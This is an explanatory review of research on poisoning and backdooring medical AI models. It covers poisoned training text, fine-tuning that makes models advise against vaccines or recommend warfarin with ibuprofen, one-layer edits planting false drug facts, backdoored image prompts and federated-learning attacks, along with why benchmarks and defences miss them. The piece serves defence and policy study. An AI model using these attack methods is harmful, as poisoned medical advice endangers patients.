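Alber and colleagues estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, with 70 billion weights and two trillion tokens of training text, would take 40,000 articles. This assumes the poisoned share must stay at 0.001%. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, as in the 250-document study, far fewer might be enough. But the share may matter more here, because false claims about vaccines compete with every accurate article on the subject, while a rare trigger phrase has no clean text to compete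 with. Alber and colleagues did not vary the number and the share separately. They also did not poison any commercial model, although their own institution, NYU Langone, describes them as injecting misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2.

### Why the medical benchmarks did not react

The researchers tested the models on two general benchmarks and five medical ones: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, and the clinical knowledge and professional medicine sections of MMLU. Poisoned and clean models performed about equally well on all five medical benchmarks.

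Benchmark scores can stay unchanged partly because the tests cover far more topics than the attacks target. MedMCQA alone spans more than 2,000 healthcare topics, while the attack on each field targeted ten. The tests range from 265 to 4,183 questions. On the smallest, a score of 30% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so small losses would not be visible.

The models were also weak by current standards. Language models this small and this lightly trained tend to score only slightly better than guessing on medical exams, so poisoning has little room to lower their scores. The result therefore does not show that the same benchmarks would fail to detect the same attack on a large, capable model.

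Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies on poisoned models: telling the model to follow the best evidence, adding relevant PubMed abstracts to the prompt, and training it further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful content. This is weak evidence against the first two, because the researchers tested them on the model with the 0.001% dose, where the harm itself was barely significant. With a similar number of passages, a remedy could have removed most of the effect without producing a statistically significant reduction. The models had also never learnt to follow instructions, so they were poorly equipped to use the instruction or the abstracts.

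### Screening answers against a knowledge graph

The team's own defence checks a model's answers instead of its data or weights. Each entry in its knowledge graph links two medical terms by a relation, such as "may treat" or "may cause". The graph, called BIOS, contains 21,706 terms and 416,302 entries after the researchers removed synonyms. The screen works as follows:

1. GPT-4 extracts each medical claim from the answer and writes it as a term, a relation and another term.
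2. A small language model trained on PubMed searches converts each part into a list of numbers, so that terms with similar meanings get similar numbers. "Lung cancer" can then match "lung carcinoma".
3. The program finds the closest terms and relation in the graph. If there is an exact match, it ignores the looser ones.
4. It checks whether the graph contains the complete claim.
5. If the claim was negative, it reverses the result.
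6. It flags claims that have no support.

For example, an answer might state that aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain). The program searches for "aspirin, may treat, haemorrhagic stroke" and does not find it. Because the claim is negative, the program counts the missing entry as support and passes the claim.

The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages and had an F1 score of 85.7%, but these figures overstate its performance because it also flagged about 56% of harmless passages. The supplement also reports a precision of 80.3% (the share of flagged passages that were harmful) and an accuracy of 78.1%. Together, the four figures imply that about 714 of every 1,000 test passages were harmful, and that the screen flagged about 657 of those and about 161 of the 286 harmless ones.

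| Method | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 extracts claims, BIOS graph | 91.9% | 80.3% | 85.7% | 56% |
| Manual extraction, BIOS graph | 93.0% | 80.9% | 86.5% | 22% |
| GPT-4 extracts claims, UMLS graph | 94.5% | 72.1% | 81.8% | 92% |
| Flag every passage | 100% | 71% | 83% | 100% |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful passages that the method flags. The F1 score means little here because most of the test passages were harmful. As the last row shows, a program that flagged every passage in the same mix would score 83% by calculation, only about three points below the screen. UMLS, a US government collection of medical vocabularies, reached 81.8% while recognising only about 11% of true claims.

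Extraction seems to cause many of the false alarms. With manual extraction, the implied false-positive rate fell to 22%, though that test apparently had a more even mix of harmful and harmless passages. When the researchers skipped extraction and took claims directly from the graph, scrambling some to make them false, the F1 score was 99.3%. But this was an easy test, since the true claims came from the same graph used to check them.

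In real use, harmful claims should be much rarer than in the test. Suppose a chatbot makes 10,000 medical claims, 1% of them harmful, and a screen has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. The screen catches 90 of the 100 harmful claims but wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so one in 12 of its 1,080 alerts is real. At the rates measured on the test passages, the screen would instead raise about 5,600 alerts, and only one in 61 would be real.

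Screening against a knowledge graph also has limits that better extraction would not remove. The screen flags a true claim about a new treatment until someone adds it to the graph. It passes an answer that leaves out a vital warning, because the answer contains no false claim. A program compiled BIOS from PubMed papers, and TechSpot notes that PubMed includes outdated treatments, so the graph may support some bad advice.

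The screen also doesn't account for the patient's circumstances. A graph would support the true statement "MRI may diagnose a brain tumour" even if the model recommended an MRI for a patient who didn't need one. The screen is therefore much better suited to catching false general statements, which are what Alber and colleagues' models produced, than bad decisions about individual patients.

NYU Langone describes the method as easy to run on consumer hardware. The tested version sent each answer to GPT-4 for extraction, so a hospital that must keep patient information in-house would need to use a local model for that step and measure its error rate again.

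### Advice that changes after fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on summaries of 1,000 hospital notes paired with clean or poisoned answers, then asked them for advice on about 200 other patients. The three tasks were prevention (whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine), treatment (which drugs to prescribe) and diagnosis (which tests to order). The dangerous prescription combined ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, which can cause serious bleeding.

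| Share of patients for whom the model recommended | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama-3.3 70B, clean | Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| The dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| An ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% | 36.3% | 100% |
| A CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |

The altered models' advice included ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The models generated plausible reasons for this advice. They behaved similarly on patient summaries from a different source, so the change was not limited to one hospital's style of notes.

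Most exam scores moved by less than four points, though the drug-combination model had a larger drop. The vaccine model lost 3.7 points on MedMCQA, nearly four times the standard error of the difference. Its score of 69.9% was below those of all three clean models (72.4% to 73.6%). A buyer with several clean models for comparison might have noticed the drop, but it would not have shown that the problem involved vaccines.

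The attack needed a large share of poisoned examples. Its effect grew as the share rose, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only at around 75%. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, planted backdoors with a fixed number of examples. The difference is probably because this attack had no trigger to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Clean and poisoned examples gave opposite answers to the same sort of question, so each weakened the other's effect. A hospital may therefore get some protection by mixing in trustworthy examples on the same task.

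In adapters for Llama-3.3 70B, the largest weights also tended to be bigger after training on 50% poisoned data than after training on clean data, and bigger still with 100%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that without a clean adapter for comparison, a defender can't tell whether a model's weights are unusually large. Shrinking the largest weights cut the attack success rate for X-rays from 100% to 72% but lowered it less on tasks where the attack was stronger.

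Rewording each question before giving it to the model helped more in some cases, lowering the attack success rate by an average of 43 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 17 for Llama-3.3 70B. The researchers found that an attacker could largely get around this defence. They also asked GPT-4 to tell clean answers from malicious ones and reported an accuracy below 1%. Guessing would normally be right half the time, so the figure probably means GPT-4 recognised fewer than 1% of the malicious answers.

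### Editing single medical facts

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues edited model weights directly, without a poisoned dataset. They edited four open-weight models with 6 to 8 billion weights, including Meditron-7B, which specialises in medicine. Each edit changed about 1.1% of the weights, all in one layer, so that the model linked a medical term to a false fact. The researchers tested 1,025 such facts.

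The edited models also gave the false fact when the question was worded differently, and sometimes made further claims based on it. After one edit, GPT-J described nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar in several contexts. A doctor checked 50 of the test entries, which GPT-4o had helped to write, and found 47 fully consistent with the intended false fact.

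Han and colleagues conclude from the unchanged perplexity that the attack is hard to detect. But a few wrong facts about drugs would hardly change perplexity on general text. The result shows that the edits did not damage the model's language, but it is weak evidence that a medical test would miss them.

Another of their experiments suggests that a test can reveal the edits if it covers the right facts. They wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam and used them to alter Llama-3 8B. The altered model gave a different answer from the original on 36% of the questions. Some of the changed answers may be correct, but a tester who had the original model's answers would almost certainly notice such a large difference.

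Comparing weights with the original should also expose an edit confined to one layer, provided nobody has fine-tuned the model since. The researchers recommend checking a model's hash against the official one and having people with clinical backgrounds approve each update. But hospitals often adapt models to their own work, after which the hash will no longer match.

### Backdoors in imaging and health-record models

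Many medical image models compare a picture with the written name of each possible diagnosis and choose the closest match. A hospital can adapt such a model with little computation by keeping its weights fixed and learning a *prompt*, here a short list of numbers placed before each diagnosis's name. Prompts are small and easy to share. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt can carry a backdoor, using four models and six collections of chest X-rays and tissue images.

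The table shows five of the team's 12 combinations of model and images. The last column gives the attack success rate after a repair they developed.

| Model and images | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, backdoored prompt | Attack success | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% | 5.1% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC X-rays | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% | 19.2% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100% | 54.4% |
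| PLIP, bowel cancer tissue | 90.8% | 87.8% | 98.2% | 21.2% |
| QuiltNet, bowel cancer tissue | 89.9% | 89.3% | 95.5% | 66.6% |

In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy on clean images fell by no more than three points or rose. The exception, MedCLIP on the MIMIC X-rays, lost 11.3 points, enough for an ordinary test to reveal a problem. The figures for clean prompts come from an earlier study, so some of the smaller differences may reflect changes in the set-up.

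The repair needs a small set of correctly labelled clean images. It learns a new prompt that classifies them well while differing as much as possible from the suspect prompt. The defender doesn't have to know the trigger or change the model. Across all 12 combinations, the repair lowered the average attack success rate from 96% to about 40%. Some of the remaining successes will be ordinary mistakes, since even clean models often choose the wrong diagnosis. But ordinary mistakes cannot explain a 66.6% success rate on tissue images that the repaired model otherwise classifies with 96% accuracy.

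Khan and colleagues also moved backdoored prompts between models. Prompts made for MedCLIP kept nearly all their effect on BioMedCLIP, while those made for BioMedCLIP lost much of theirs on MedCLIP. A hospital therefore can't assume that a backdoored prompt is harmless because it was made for a different model. The triggered images also did not form a separate group in the model's activations, so activation clustering might miss them.

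To use such a backdoor, an attacker has to alter the patient's image before the model reads it. The need for access to the imaging system limits who could carry out the attack, and gaining that access would be a serious breach in itself. The researchers describe their trigger as imperceptible, but it also included a small patch in one corner of the image, which staff might notice.

A model that explains its answers can have a backdoor too. *Birds look like cars* (2025) reports an attack on PIP-Net, a classifier designed to show which parts of a picture it relied on. In tests on skin lesions and bone X-rays, the trigger changed about 85% of the model's predictions. The attack lowered accuracy on ordinary images by up to five points. A careful buyer who had the original model could detect that drop by comparing the two.

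*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes BadCLM, a backdoor in models that use clinical notes to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. If the trigger made the model rate a dying patient as low-risk, staff might give that patient less attention. An attacker could put the trigger in the patient's notes, where many people can add text, instead of altering an image.

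### Training shared between hospitals

Hospitals often want to train a model together but cannot pool their patients' records. In *federated learning*, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes and returns the updated model to all the hospitals. One dishonest hospital can therefore affect the model that the others use.

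*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 50 hospitals that each contribute 20,000 records. If one hospital adds 250 poisoned records, they make up only 0.025% of the total, too small a share for anyone looking at the combined data to notice. They make up about 1.2% of that hospital's own data, so a check there has a better chance of finding them, but nobody else can make that check if the hospital is the attacker.

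The coordinator can limit the influence of unusual updates. Suppose five hospitals propose changing a weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 6.0. The average is 2.0, but the median is 1.0, so using the median removes the last hospital's influence. This defense fails if a dishonest hospital keeps its updates within the normal range. It can also exclude honest hospitals. For example, a children's hospital has different patients from the rest, so its updates may look like an attack, and if the coordinator ignores them, the model will work badly for children.

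Privacy protections make poisoning harder to detect. An update can reveal information about patients, so some systems encrypt the updates and let the coordinator see only their sum. The coordinator then cannot compare updates from different hospitals or work out later which hospital sent the poisoned one.

Abtahi and colleagues list a simulated experiment with 10,000 examples per participant, in which 250 poisoned examples from one participant made the attack succeed at least 60% of the time. They conclude from this and similar results that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI regardless of dataset size. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because many of the experiments in their review used general image collections or ordinary language tasks, and Yang and colleagues found that the share of poisoned data mattered a great deal for medical advice.

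### Laboratory attacks and clinical incidents

All the attacks in this section were laboratory experiments on models not used to treat patients. None of the studies documents a confirmed case of poisoning or tampering in a medical AI system in clinical use.

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and used them to build eight scenarios, including attacks on organ allocation and intensive-care triage. They label the scenarios as projections and base their estimates of how long detection would take, often six to 12 months or more, on expert judgement. In one scenario, people with scripted medical histories visit clinics so that false records enter the data for future models. An interview published by Karolinska Institutet (2026), where some of the researchers work, also describes this scenario as hypothetical and "not a documented incident".

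The lack of confirmed cases is weak reassurance, because hospitals have few ways of telling an attack from an ordinary fault. Clean models also give bad medical advice, so a doctor who sees such an error has no reason to suspect poisoning. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* summarises a study that tested nine leading language models with more than a million prompts and found that they can repeat false medical claims when these appear in realistic hospital notes.

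Normal behaviour also varies too much between models to serve as a standard. Before any fine-tuning, the models that Yang and colleagues tested recommended the COVID-19 vaccine for between 8% and 100% of the same patients. A low rate doesn't show that a model has been altered, because the unaltered Llama-2 70B also rarely recommended the vaccine.

Poisoning that harms one group of patients is especially easy to mistake for ordinary bias. For decades, doctors in the United States estimated kidney function with a formula that took race into account. Until 2022, this delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation. The delays did not result from an attack, but Abtahi and colleagues point out that poisoning with a similar effect could pass for this kind of bias, and that hospitals might need years of transplant results to notice it.

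### Rare conditions, small test sets and privacy

Rare diseases make these problems worse. Suppose a hospital tests an X-ray model on 500 of its own images, five of which show a rare condition. A clean model detects 90% of such cases, and an altered one detects 50%. If the hospital requires a model to find at least four of the five, the altered model has a 19% chance of passing, and the clean model has an 8% chance of failing. With 200 cases, the clean model would find about 180 and the altered one about 100, which would be an obvious difference, but one hospital might take decades to collect that many cases.

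Hospitals could pool their rare cases for testing, but privacy laws complicate this. The same laws make it harder to trace a suspicious record to its source or compare records across many patients. Abtahi and colleagues argue that HIPAA (the US health privacy law) and the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) can therefore shield attackers unintentionally. They also note that both laws allow some data processing for security and for running a health service. The obstacle is often institutions' fear of breaking the rules, which leads many to avoid searching identifiable records on a large scale. A hospital can prepare by deciding who may investigate a suspected attack and which records they may use.

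A hospital can detect poisoning with less data by monitoring a model's recommendations than by waiting for patients' outcomes. At the rates that Yang and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, poisoning would raise the number of MRI recommendations among 50 similar patients from about 23 to about 48. A hospital that tracked the rate would see the change within days of installing the altered version. Monitoring does not help if the model was altered before the hospital first used it, or if the backdoor affects only a few patients.

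Hospitals could also run models from different suppliers on the same cases and look for disagreements. Abtahi and colleagues propose such a system, called MEDLEY, but nobody has validated it for detecting poisoning. They note that even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. If models disagreed as often, 10,000 scans would produce 300 to 500 disagreements, and an attack that added 20 more would go unnoticed. If all 20 fell in a group of 100 patients, where three to five disagreements would be normal, they would stand out. Hospitals would therefore need to count disagreements separately for each group. Products from different suppliers may also share a starting model and any backdoor in it.

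Limiting what a model can output makes some tampering easier to detect. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of Dynasmile, a system for orthodontists that reduces a video of a smile to 13 points on the face and eight measurements. A program can reject anatomically impossible measurements, but it can't detect wrong measurements that are plausible.

### What regulators require

Regulators mostly deal with poisoning indirectly, through rules on data quality and performance. According to Abtahi and colleagues, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers the whole life of an AI medical device, and the agency expects manufacturers to plan changes in advance and monitor performance after release. The guidance focuses on drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or medical practice change, and monitoring for drift would probably miss a backdoor. Tests for poisoning are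 not a standard part of approval under the guidance.

Abtahi and colleagues say that the EU's AI Act and Medical Device Regulation also lack specific requirements for testing medical AI against deliberate attacks. They are right that neither law requires particular tests, but Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to tampering with pre-trained components. Other articles cover the quality of training data and monitoring after release. As of December 2026, these duties did not yet apply to AI in medical devices.

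The researchers want regulators to require tests for poisoning before approval, monitoring for it afterward, and reports of suspected manipulation. Reporting might be the best way to find out whether attacks are happening, because a single hospital may see only a few odd results. They also see an opportunity in the European Health Data Space, which will connect health data from 27 countries and about 450 million people. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt its detailed rules, which could include security requirements for models that several countries train together.
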